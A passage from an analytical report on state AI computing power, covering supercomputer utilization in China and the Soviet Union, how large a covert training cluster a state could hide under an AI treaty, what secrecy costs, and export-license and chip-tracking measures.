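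The university designed its own accelerator instead and finished the upgrade about two years late. In June 2016, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and cost about 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million). Chinese engineers had already built a large supercomputer with an earlier processor from the same family in 2011, which is a reason not to credit the American ban for TaihuLight.

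TaihuLight ranked first on Linpack, the standard speed test, which solves a large set of equations in which every variable affects every other. It reached 93 petaFLOP/s, or 74 percent of its 125 petaFLOP/s peak. On another test, HPCG, it reached only 0.37 petaFLOP/s, or 0.3 percent of peak. HPCG is closer to what many scientific programs do, because it solves equations in which each variable affects only a few others, as in simulations of heat or airflow.

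Slow memory causes the gap. Each TaihuLight processor can perform about 3 × 10^12 operations a second, but its memory delivers only 136 gigabytes a second, or 17 billion 64-bit numbers. To stay busy, the processor must use each number it fetches about 180 times, which is possible in Linpack and in AI training. In HPCG, the processor fetches roughly 12 bytes for every two operations, so memory speed alone limits the whole machine to about 0.9 petaFLOP/s. The designers put most of their effort into arithmetic speed, which raises a machine's Linpack score.

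A low HPCG score doesn't prove waste, though. El Capitan, the world's fastest machine in 2025, scored 17.4 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, about 0.6 percent of its peak. Fast memory is expensive, and nearly all recent supercomputers have too little of it to score well on this test. Japan's K computer was an exception. It had less than a tenth of TaihuLight's peak speed but scored higher on HPCG, with 0.55 petaFLOP/s in 2016.

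The performance users got from the Chinese machines depended on their programmers. Chi Xuebin, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing center, said that some Tianhe-2 users would need years or even a decade to write suitable code. But a Chinese team rewrote an atmospheric model for TaihuLight, ran it at about 8 petaFLOP/s and won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing. A year later another team won the prize with an earthquake simulation that ran at 18.9 petaFLOP/s, or 15 percent of the machine's peak. Both teams had to redesign their programs around the processor's slow memory, much as DeepSeek's engineers later redesigned a model around slow links between chips.

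### Soviet computing

For four decades, the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet Union. They coordinated the controls through a committee called CoCom, which lasted until 1994. In 1977, for example, the US government refused to let an American company sell the Soviet weather service a Cyber 76, one of the fastest computers of the time.

In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to build a family of mainframes compatible with IBM's System/360, largely so they could run IBM's large stock of programs. N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman described these machines in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978). The first ones reached customers around 1972, eight years after IBM announced the System/360, and gave Soviet factories and ministries their first broad range of compatible computers.

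Many Soviet customers got poor value from their computers. In *Software in the Soviet Union* (1979), Goodman traced this to the planning system. A computer factory met its targets by shipping machines, so it had little reason to provide software, repairs or advice. Each customer wrote its own programs, often duplicating work others had already done. Like Chinese local officials forty years later, the factories had to meet hardware targets and lost nothing if the machines stood idle.

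Military and nuclear users did much better. From the late 1960s the nuclear and space programs relied on the BESM-6, a Soviet computer that performed about a million operations a second, and scientists at physics institutes wrote much of its system software themselves. Its most ambitious successor, the El'brus-2, had up to ten processors and was used for missile defense, nuclear weapons design and space flight control. In *High-Speed Computers of the Soviet Union* (1988), Peter Wolcott and Goodman explained how Soviet designers made up for slow components by running several processors in parallel.

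The sponsors could make good use of the machines they had, but they couldn't get Soviet factories to make better components on time. The El'brus-2 wasn't ready until the mid-1980s, and even with ten processors it was slower at arithmetic than the Cray-1, which American laboratories had been using since 1976.

### Audits of American computers

Democracies with free access to chips also waste computing capacity. In 1998 the US Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, published *Department of Energy Does Not Effectively Manage Its Supercomputers*. The department, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, had more supercomputing power than any other organization in the country. The auditors found that its laboratories used only about 59 percent of their available supercomputer capacity in 1997 and were missing chances to share machines while planning to buy more.

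Some of the unused 41 percent was probably unavoidable, because a machine has to clear out smaller jobs before it runs a very large one, which leaves some processors idle. But the users were experts with an important task and generous funding. If they left that much capacity unused, a new project in another country shouldn't expect to use all of its own.

NASA had the opposite problem. Its inspector general reported in 2024 that the agency's supercomputers had far more work than they could handle, and that its main facility had more than 18,000 conventional processors but only 48 graphics chips. Some teams bought their own computers rather than wait, including the Space Launch System rocket team, which was spending about $250,000 a year on them. A shortage of computing power keeps machines busy, but if nobody decides which jobs matter most, it can also lead teams to buy separate computers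 that are hard to run well.

### When states use computers well

Where expensive computers were used well, the organization that controlled the machine also needed the results. Soviet weapons laboratories needed their calculations finished, just as Alibaba needs its chips to serve customers. A Chinese county that built a data center to meet an investment target had met the target by the time the building opened, so it had less reason to keep the computers busy. Needing the results probably matters more than whether the owner is a state or a company, since it also explains why the Chinese state telecom companies do better than the local governments.

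A powerful sponsor helps because it can get electricity, parts and priority from other organizations, though it can't always get quality, as the El'brus delays show. Scarcity also helps if someone has the authority to rank the jobs. The Energy Department's laboratories had little reason to share their computers when auditors visited, because they had spare capacity and money to buy more.

A clear task lets engineers design the machine and the software together. The sponsors of a supercomputer that must serve hundreds of research groups can't do this, and they may optimize for a public ranking instead. Training one large model is a very clear task, so in this respect it suits a state project well.

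Having expert staff is probably the hardest condition to meet for AI, because buying chips is much faster than developing people with the experience to run them well. UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* reports that, according to CAICT's Wang Yue, operators with different levels of skill get clearly different amounts of effective compute from the same amount of hardware. He points to how engineers divide up the work, manage network congestion and recover from faults.

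### Would a priority military project be one of the good cases?

A secret project to train a frontier model for China's military would differ in most respects from the idle county data centers. It would have a powerful sponsor, a clear task and too few chips to leave any idle on purpose. The data centers are therefore weak evidence about how such a project would go, and they don't show that China can't use its chips.

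The main doubt is whether the PLA has the right staff. It has good computer engineers, since its defense university built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, but China's experience with training very large models is mostly in companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meituan. The government could hire some of their staff or order them to join. That would slow the commercial laboratories whose models the military already uses, and the recruits would have to work under secrecy rules that also reduce efficiency.

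High priority doesn't guarantee honest management either. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with US intelligence assessments, that corruption in China's Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear weapons, had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silos with lids that didn't work properly. The claims came from a rival country, but China did remove several of the force's senior commanders in 2023.

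The public record leaves out the programs that matter most here. China has stopped submitting details of its most advanced supercomputers to the world ranking, according to Jack Dongarra, one of the ranking's founders, cited by Chen in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*. The article also mentions speculation about a huge "dark pool" of Chinese computing power, but this rests on a misleading comparison between the official total for AI compute and the ranking's figure, which was more than 6,000 times smaller. The official total counts low-precision AI arithmetic and includes companies' ordinary data centers, while the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic and relies on voluntary entries. Still, China has at least one advanced supercomputer that never appeared in the ranking, a new Sunway machine that ran the program that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize.

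Secret programs that later became public include both successes and failures. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park ran their electronic computers around the clock in 1944 and 1945, and the public learned about these machines only in the 1970s. Trailblazer, a US National Security Agency project to analyze intercepted communications, ran for several years, cost hundreds of millions of dollars more than planned and ended in 2006 without a working system. Both had a strong sponsor and plenty of experts, but Bletchley Park had a much narrower task.

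As a rough guess, a well-run priority project might keep 80 percent of its chips in service and run them at 25 percent of peak speed, a little better than the latest published results on Nvidia's newest chips. With 100,000 H100s, it would produce about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, two-thirds of the figure in the first section's example. If it used its chips as poorly as the average AI center in CAICT's data, with 37 percent in use and running at 20 percent of peak speed, it would produce about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, still more than twice the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

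## How much computing could a state hide, and what does secrecy cost?

The last section's estimate for a priority project, 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, assumed that nobody had to hide its 100,000 chips. A state that wants secrecy can hide the data center itself or only its purpose. Satellites can photograph Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, for example, but the images don't show whose jobs run there. For a large project, hiding the building is probably much harder than hiding its purpose.

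No treaty currently requires states to declare their data centers, but intelligence agencies want to know how much computing power rivals have. The question matters even more for proposed AI treaties, because a limit on declared chips would achieve little if a state could keep enough undeclared ones.

### What outsiders can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most unconcealed data centers with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller ones are much harder to detect. If a state tries to conceal its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

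Investigators can look for hidden clusters by tracing chips through sales records, building permits, company documents and informants. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its count to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

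The limit is looser for China than for most countries. Epoch AI's count covers chips from American designers, so it leaves out the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had made by the end of 2025. Outsiders can't check that number against a foreign seller's accounts. Knowing that 1.12 million chips are in China also doesn't reveal which buildings hold them. However, the million untraced chips probably belong to thousands of owners around the world, and a state would have to gather them to build a cluster.

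The other way to search is to look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider cooling equipment the best sign. A data center with 10,000 H100s can fit in about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of the rest. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and a site with 100 has no distinctive outward sign.

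Electricity records offer limited help in finding hidden data centers. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories and large hospitals also draw power around the clock, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A foreign government can't read the records unless the power company cooperates. There are also many more sites to check if the search includes smaller ones. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

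### Where the 10-megawatt figure comes from

The 10-megawatt threshold rests on one test of one program, a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that predicts whether a satellite image shows a data center. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four misses are too few to show where the threshold lies. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so we don't know whether the program would work well at 5 megawatts. False alarms are also a problem, because if a country has 500,000 large buildings and the program wrongly flags 1 percent of them, analysts have 5,000 sites to check by other means. Intelligence agencies have better images than Clymer did, as well as informants and intercepted messages, so they can probably find smaller sites than his program can.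 But the test didn't measure how well any method works against a state that is trying to hide its sites.

The amount of compute that fits under a megawatt threshold also depends on the chip. Ten megawatts would run about 4,800 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips, as at the Inner Mongolia site, and about 12,000 with the newer Nvidia chips in the big Malaysian data center. So a state that has to use its own chips can fit less than half as much compute into a site with the same power.

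### What a small site could do

The table shows what hidden sites of different sizes could produce if they ran as well as the last section's priority project, with 80 percent of chips in service and 25 percent utilization. The middle columns follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders find it? | Useful compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Yes, and hard to conceal | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
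| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Mostly, unless concealed | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Much harder | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Not from the outside | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

Whether a missed site matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit the compute used in a training run. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would both set the limit at 10^27. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six days and 10^25 in about two months, but would need almost 16 years to reach 10^27.

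A low limit on training compute is much harder to enforce than a high one, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the limits to fall. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model takes less compute to train, so a treaty has to forbid smaller runs to provide the same safety. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a treaty to fail. Tracking new chips should hold up better because only a few factories make them. If that tracking works, inspectors only have to find hidden chips made before the treaty started.

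### The AI Futures Project's estimate

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes scenarios about the future of AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and count each other's chips. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts its covert project a year before the deal and runs it competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

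In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was about 1.5 million before it allowed for the chance of detection. The covert project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000.

In the count that *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) describes, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would declare them first, and within a year every company with more than about 2,800 would account for its holdings. Investigators would be unable to trace about 1 percent of chip sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners scrapped the chips. Satellite images would reveal half of that 1 percent, and both governments would then offer money and amnesty to anyone who came forward with the rest.

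Other accounts of the plan give similar numbers, but they all describe the same group's work, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate more reliable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare.

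The estimate looks low today. At the end of 2025, 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute was about 290,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million, and ChinaTalk's range for all of China's compute spans 3 million, or about 14 percent of the world total. Public estimates this uncertain can't show that a hidden project has less than 1 percent of the world's compute. Intelligence agencies may be able to count more accurately. But the upper end of 1.4 percent depends heavily on tracking that governments haven't built yet, and a state that started diverting chips now could probably hide more.

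The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project of this size would fall behind anyway. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research in 2029, which is 200 times what the covert project has. World compute then grows to 60 billion by 2034, so 500,000 hidden chips shrink from 0.25 percent of the total to less than 0.001 percent. Alexander reports that the group calculated a hidden 1.5 percent share would need more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage. The conclusion that hidden projects would fall behind depends largely on everyone else adding chips very fast. In the discussion of the announcement, the group conceded that 100,000 hidden chips might confer a real advantage if other countries had stopped building AI.

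The group says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the analysis a lot.

### Objections from both sides

Some readers think the group worries too much about cheating. One commenter on the announcement argued that two governments frightened enough to sign such a deal probably wouldn't want to break it. The commenter also put the chance of spies uncovering a covert project at more than 70 percent, and said a hidden AI would still need factories and robots to turn its intelligence into power, which other countries would notice. Another commenter replied that the temptation to cheat would remain, because each side always gains an advantage from an AI somewhat more capable than the deal allows. That reply seems right to me about motives, but it doesn't address the risk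 of getting caught.

Other readers worry that the plan relies too much on counting chips. If researchers discover a far more efficient way to train AI, a small hidden cluster could be enough for a covert project. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter asked how the model of covert projects handles a sudden new architecture. The reply was that such jumps have rarely happened with much less compute than the leading projects have.

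That answer deals with sudden jumps, but steady progress may be the bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, then two years from now a hidden site of 10,000 chips could do what takes 90,000 today. The AI Futures Project recognizes this and wants the deal to slow research on algorithms, so that progress comes mostly from adding chips that inspectors can see. Its conclusion about hidden chips therefore depends on a second policy that is harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily find out what a few dozen researchers in a closed institute have discovered.

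Inspectors may also suspect a covert project without being able to prove it. An essay by Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI, points out that somebody would have to decide whether a gap in the count was an accounting error or a covert project. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the 1 percent of sales that investigators can't trace would come to 2 million, four times the size of the covert project in the scenario. An inspector therefore couldn't conclude much from the gap alone.

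### The price of secrecy

Chips in a hidden project do less work than the same chips would do in the open. Secrecy can lower every term in the formula from the first section: the number of chips, the share in service, their utilization, their speed compared with rivals' chips, and how long they run.

The biggest drawback of secrecy is probably that it limits the size of a site. In 90 days, a single hidden site of 10,000 H100s would produce three-quarters of the compute used to train GPT-4, but less than a thirtieth of what a cluster like GPT-6 Astra's could produce in that time.

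Linking several sites gives a project more chips but lowers their utilization. Chips training a model with a trillion parameters exchange about a terabyte of results after each step, at one byte per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second line between two cities would take over 13 minutes to carry that, while a step normally takes seconds.

Researchers have found ways to exchange much less data. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a Google DeepMind method in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model and merge them only occasionally. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and the finished models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. But the largest had 4 billion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion. Another team has since used a related method to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 20 separate groups of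 chips. It is roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The team didn't train the same model in the normal way for comparison, so it is unclear how much compute the slow links wasted. Nobody has published a run of this kind close to the size of the leading models.

A covert project can't send faulty parts back to the manufacturer or call its engineers, as commercial operators do, so fewer of its chips would stay in service. Meta's records from a 16,384-chip cluster give a rough idea of the loss. Over 54 days, Meta traced about 220 of 419 interruptions to the chips or their memory, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips per year. If every such fault ruined a chip and there were no spares, 91 percent of the chips would be left after one year and 69 percent after four.

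The loss is probably smaller, because a restart fixes many faults, though older chips may fail more often. The commenter who expected spies to find a covert project also thought most chips would break after about five years, but Meta's record suggests that more than 60 percent would still work by then. A state could keep some of its chips as spares, but it would then have fewer in use at the start.

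Even chips that keep working become outdated. IFP found that past generations of AI chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years. A covert project that can't buy replacements is limited to its original peak speed. If the computing used in leading training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a cluster that could match the leaders in its first year would have a twenty-fifth of what they use two years later.

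Secrecy also limits who can work on the project and what they may tell each other. In a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described supervising technicians who ran IBM calculating machines for the Manhattan Project without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Then Robert Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman credited the change to the technicians, who began working nights and inventing better procedures once they knew the purpose. He was a storyteller, and the exact figures may be too neat.

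A large training run depends on the same kind of initiative. DeepSeek's engineers kept their H800s busy by changing the model, the software and the communication schedule together, and people who know only their own part of a project can't do that. A covert project also can't ask a chipmaker to fix the chipmaker's software or advertise for engineers who have trained large models.

Rough guesses for each loss give an idea of the total. The table compares the open priority project with two hidden ones in their second or third year. One hidden project has 100,000 H100s spread over several sites with slow links, and the other has 10,000 at one site.

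| | Open project | Hidden, several sites | Hidden, one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| In-service share | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Utilization | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| Useful compute in 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

By these guesses, secrecy cuts the larger project's output by about half, a loss that a state might accept if it badly wanted the result. The 15 percent for utilization is the most doubtful number in the table, since it assumes that slow-link training works about as well for a very large model as it has for small ones. If it doesn't, the larger project would be limited to what its biggest site could do alone. A site of 10,000 chips could still train a model with three times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 used.

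Running finished models avoids most of these costs, because the copies don't have to communicate with each other. At the earlier rate of 50 users per H100, 6,500 working chips could serve 325,000 people at once. A military could hide how much it uses AI much more cheaply than it could train a leading model in secret.

### Fordow, Natanz and Biopreparat

States have hidden weapons programs before, and two underground plants that Iran built to enrich uranium show how size affects secrecy. Enrichment concentrates the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. Iran planned the first plant, at Natanz, for about 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching. An Iranian exile group revealed it in August 2002. The second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom, had room for only about 3,000. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it in September 2009, days before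 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew. American officials said they had watched the site for several years.

Iran's Fordow enrichment plant was far too small for the civilian purpose the government claimed. Fueling one large power reactor would take roughly 100,000 of the centrifuges Iran had then, but American officials estimated that 3,000 could make enough uranium for about one bomb a year. A hidden AI cluster might similarly be too small to compete with commercial laboratories but large enough to train one specialized military model.

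The smaller plant, Fordow, doesn't seem to have stayed secret much longer than the larger one. Both became public within about three years of the start of construction, before either had enriched uranium in quantity. The mountain did protect Fordow after its discovery, and the United States used its largest conventional bunker-busting bombs to attack it in June 2025. We only know about the plants that were found, so we can't infer from these two cases how often a small site stays hidden.

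Biopreparat was much larger and stayed secret much longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its own program behind Biopreparat, which claimed to develop civilian medicines. From about 1974, Biopreparat ran dozens of institutes and factories, and at its peak employed around 30,000 people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

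So a program can employ tens of thousands of people for 15 years before a senior insider exposes it. Even if Biopreparat had always been at its peak size, its staff would have worked about 450,000 person-years by the time Pasechnik left. At a rate of one such defection per 450,000 person-years, an AI project with 1,000 insiders would have about a 1 percent chance of a similar defection in five years. The real chance today would be much higher, because Soviet citizens could hardly travel and most of Biopreparat's staff knew only a small part of what it did. Projects can also be exposed in ways other than defection. Still, the commenter's 70 percent looks too confident for a closed state.

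Biopreparat could grow so large because it didn't hide its buildings. Its factories also made real medicines, and equipment for growing dangerous bacteria looks much like equipment for growing harmless ones. Western analysts could see many of the sites from above without knowing what went on inside. A data center can likewise use the same chips for civilian customers and a secret military project.

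Visits didn't settle the matter quickly either. In January 1991, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the work was for weapons, but their hosts denied it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the program the following year.

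## Can outsiders control what a state does with chips it holds openly?

A state that copied Biopreparat would put its secret project inside a publicly known data center, which is much cheaper than hiding a building. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If a tenth of them were used for a secret training run, with 80 percent of those in service and 25 percent utilization, they would produce about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than the last section's hidden site with 10,000 H100s would produce, and the open site's operators could still order spare parts and call the manufacturer's engineers.

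Outsiders who want to stop a state from using openly held chips for secret military projects have to control what runs on the chips. At the moment they mostly try to do this with conditions in export licenses.

### What a license asks for

Under the US rule of January 2026 on H200 exports to China, the exporter must assure BIS that the chips won't reach military users. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must also list the buyer's expected customers from China and other embargoed countries. It must verify that the buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to anyone the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. An independent American laboratory tests samples of each shipment, but only to confirm that the chips perform as described. BIS says it will routinely check parts of the exporter's statements by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't require anyone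 to visit the data center.

Nearly all the information about how the chips are used therefore comes from the buyer, and it would be hard to check. For example, the clause on trained models, read literally, would stop a cloud company from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models, so to enforce the clause BIS would have to know which chips trained each one. That would be difficult because a company like Alibaba owns several kinds.

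BIS has approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China on these terms, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (November 2026). About 272,000 of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent, on the list since January 2025, got permission for 150,000. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were added permanently only in June 2026, after BIS had approved their chips.

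These approvals don't show that the Chinese military got any of the chips. Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself bar a company from buying them, and Tencent disputes its listing. Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China, including those already approved. But under the approvals, one part of the US government would rely on a company to screen its own customers while another part considers that company a military supplier.

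Nvidia's top lawyer told House investigators that the company had asked two buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, to comment on the proposed license terms and had passed their views to US agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department changed anything as a result. The department says it has long discussed license terms with applicants.

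### Military-civil fusion

Even an honest buyer may not be free to refuse the military. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and equipment. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became head of a new commission to carry it out. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company can promise an American exporter that it will keep military customers off its chips, but its government could tell it to let them on and keep quiet about it.

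The policy doesn't mean that every Chinese company works for the PLA, and many have a strong commercial reason to stay away, since they can lose access to American chips if they do military work. Officials have also used the phrase less in recent years. But outsiders can't tell a company that refuses military work from one that does it quietly.

Military use is also hard to define in a license. Translating documents for an army takes the same calculations as translating them for a shipping company. A ban on military users probably does stop some purchases, as the failed tenders of the Jiangnan Institute suggest, but it can do little about jobs run on someone else's chips, which a military could rent through a contractor with an ordinary name.

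### Five proposed remedies

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to check or limit what chips do after a sale.

| Remedy | What it would reveal or prevent | In use by December 2026? | Does it need the state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Yes, on a small share of Nvidia's chips | Not formally, but the state can forbid the software |
| Limits on linking chips | Prevent large training runs, allow most inference | Only in a mild form, on some export chips | Not if the seller builds them in |
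| Expiring licenses | Stop chips whose owner has lost permission | No | Only when it buys the chips |
| Monitors beside the chips | Which jobs the chips ran | No | Yes |
| Inspections | How many chips a site holds, and with more access what they do | Occasional visits to export customers | Yes |

### Location checks

To check a chip's location, a trusted server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 100 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. CSET estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

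Locating a chip to within 20 miles is accurate enough to catch smuggling, because it can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. It helps very little in detecting military use of a chip that China bought legally. That chip is supposed to be in China, and 20 miles is too coarse to distinguish a commercial data center in Xi'an from the blacklisted university in the same city.

Nvidia already offers monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. According to a technical post Nvidia published in May 2026, the owner installs a small program on each server, which sends Nvidia data on the chips' temperature, power use, workload and faults. On some chips it also sends a digitally signed statement every day that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings. The program can only read data, so it can't switch a chip off. When Nvidia announced the service in 2025, checking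 location was optional (Briefly, *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, out of the millions Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't say what would happen to customers who refuse. Some will probably accept quickly. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia said it would install the software if that helped its customers get approval.

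The software's signed statements work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. They don't work on the H200, the best chip that BIS has let Nvidia sell to China, because it belongs to the older Hopper generation. The Chinese government could also forbid companies to run the software, which reports to an American company every day.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or keep an inventory of them. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contained the act in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to put it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs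 on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to publish the final text and pass the bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says working prototypes already run on H100s. Now that Nvidia is selling the idea as its own, the claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak.

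The act may still require little. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits have to be random or come at very short notice, since a buyer who knows the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors rely on short-notice visits for the same reason.

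### Limits on linking chips

Another approach is to let a group of chips work together but almost cut it off from other groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links between them and a very slow connection to the outside. The group can still answer questions, because text takes up very little data, but it can't usefully join a large training run, because the groups would have to exchange far too much data.

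A connection fast enough to carry the text that chips generate can be far too slow for training. At the earlier rate of 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 128 chips produce 128,000 tokens a second, or about half a megabyte. An outside connection of one megabyte a second could carry that. But training a trillion-parameter model means exchanging about a terabyte after each step, which would take more than 11 days over the same connection. Even if better methods cut the data to a hundredth, each exchange would take nearly three hours, while a step normally takes seconds. So this limit should still work even if methods for training over slow links improve a good deal.

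In practice the connection would have to be faster, since images, video and long documents take up more room than short answers. Loading a new model over it would take as long as one exchange of training results, so operators would also need another way to do that. The limit would prevent secret frontier training, but it would not affect translation, planning or cyber work, because a single group is several times the size of most clusters in the PLA's published requests.

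The H800 was a mild version of this idea. Nvidia cut the speed of its links at the factory, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around that. The proposed limit is several hundred thousand times tighter. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors wouldn't have to see the operator's code, but they would need physical access to check that nobody adds faster connections. Nobody has applied the proposed limit to a large cluster.

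### Licenses that expire

A chipmaker could also build a chip that needs a new license every few months, or after a set amount of work. The license would be a signed code that works only on that chip. If the owner broke the rules, the issuer would stop sending codes, and the chip would slow down or stop. This would limit the time term in the formula for useful compute. If each license lasted 90 days, a state that lost permission could finish at most one long training run.

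A license that a chip must renew to keep running works without anyone entering the building. But it doesn't show what the chip is doing, so the issuer needs other evidence before it can refuse a renewal. The basic idea isn't new, since Intel has sold server processors with extra functions that customers switch on by buying a license, but Intel was not trying to keep out a foreign government. No AI chip on the market is publicly known to need renewable permission to run.

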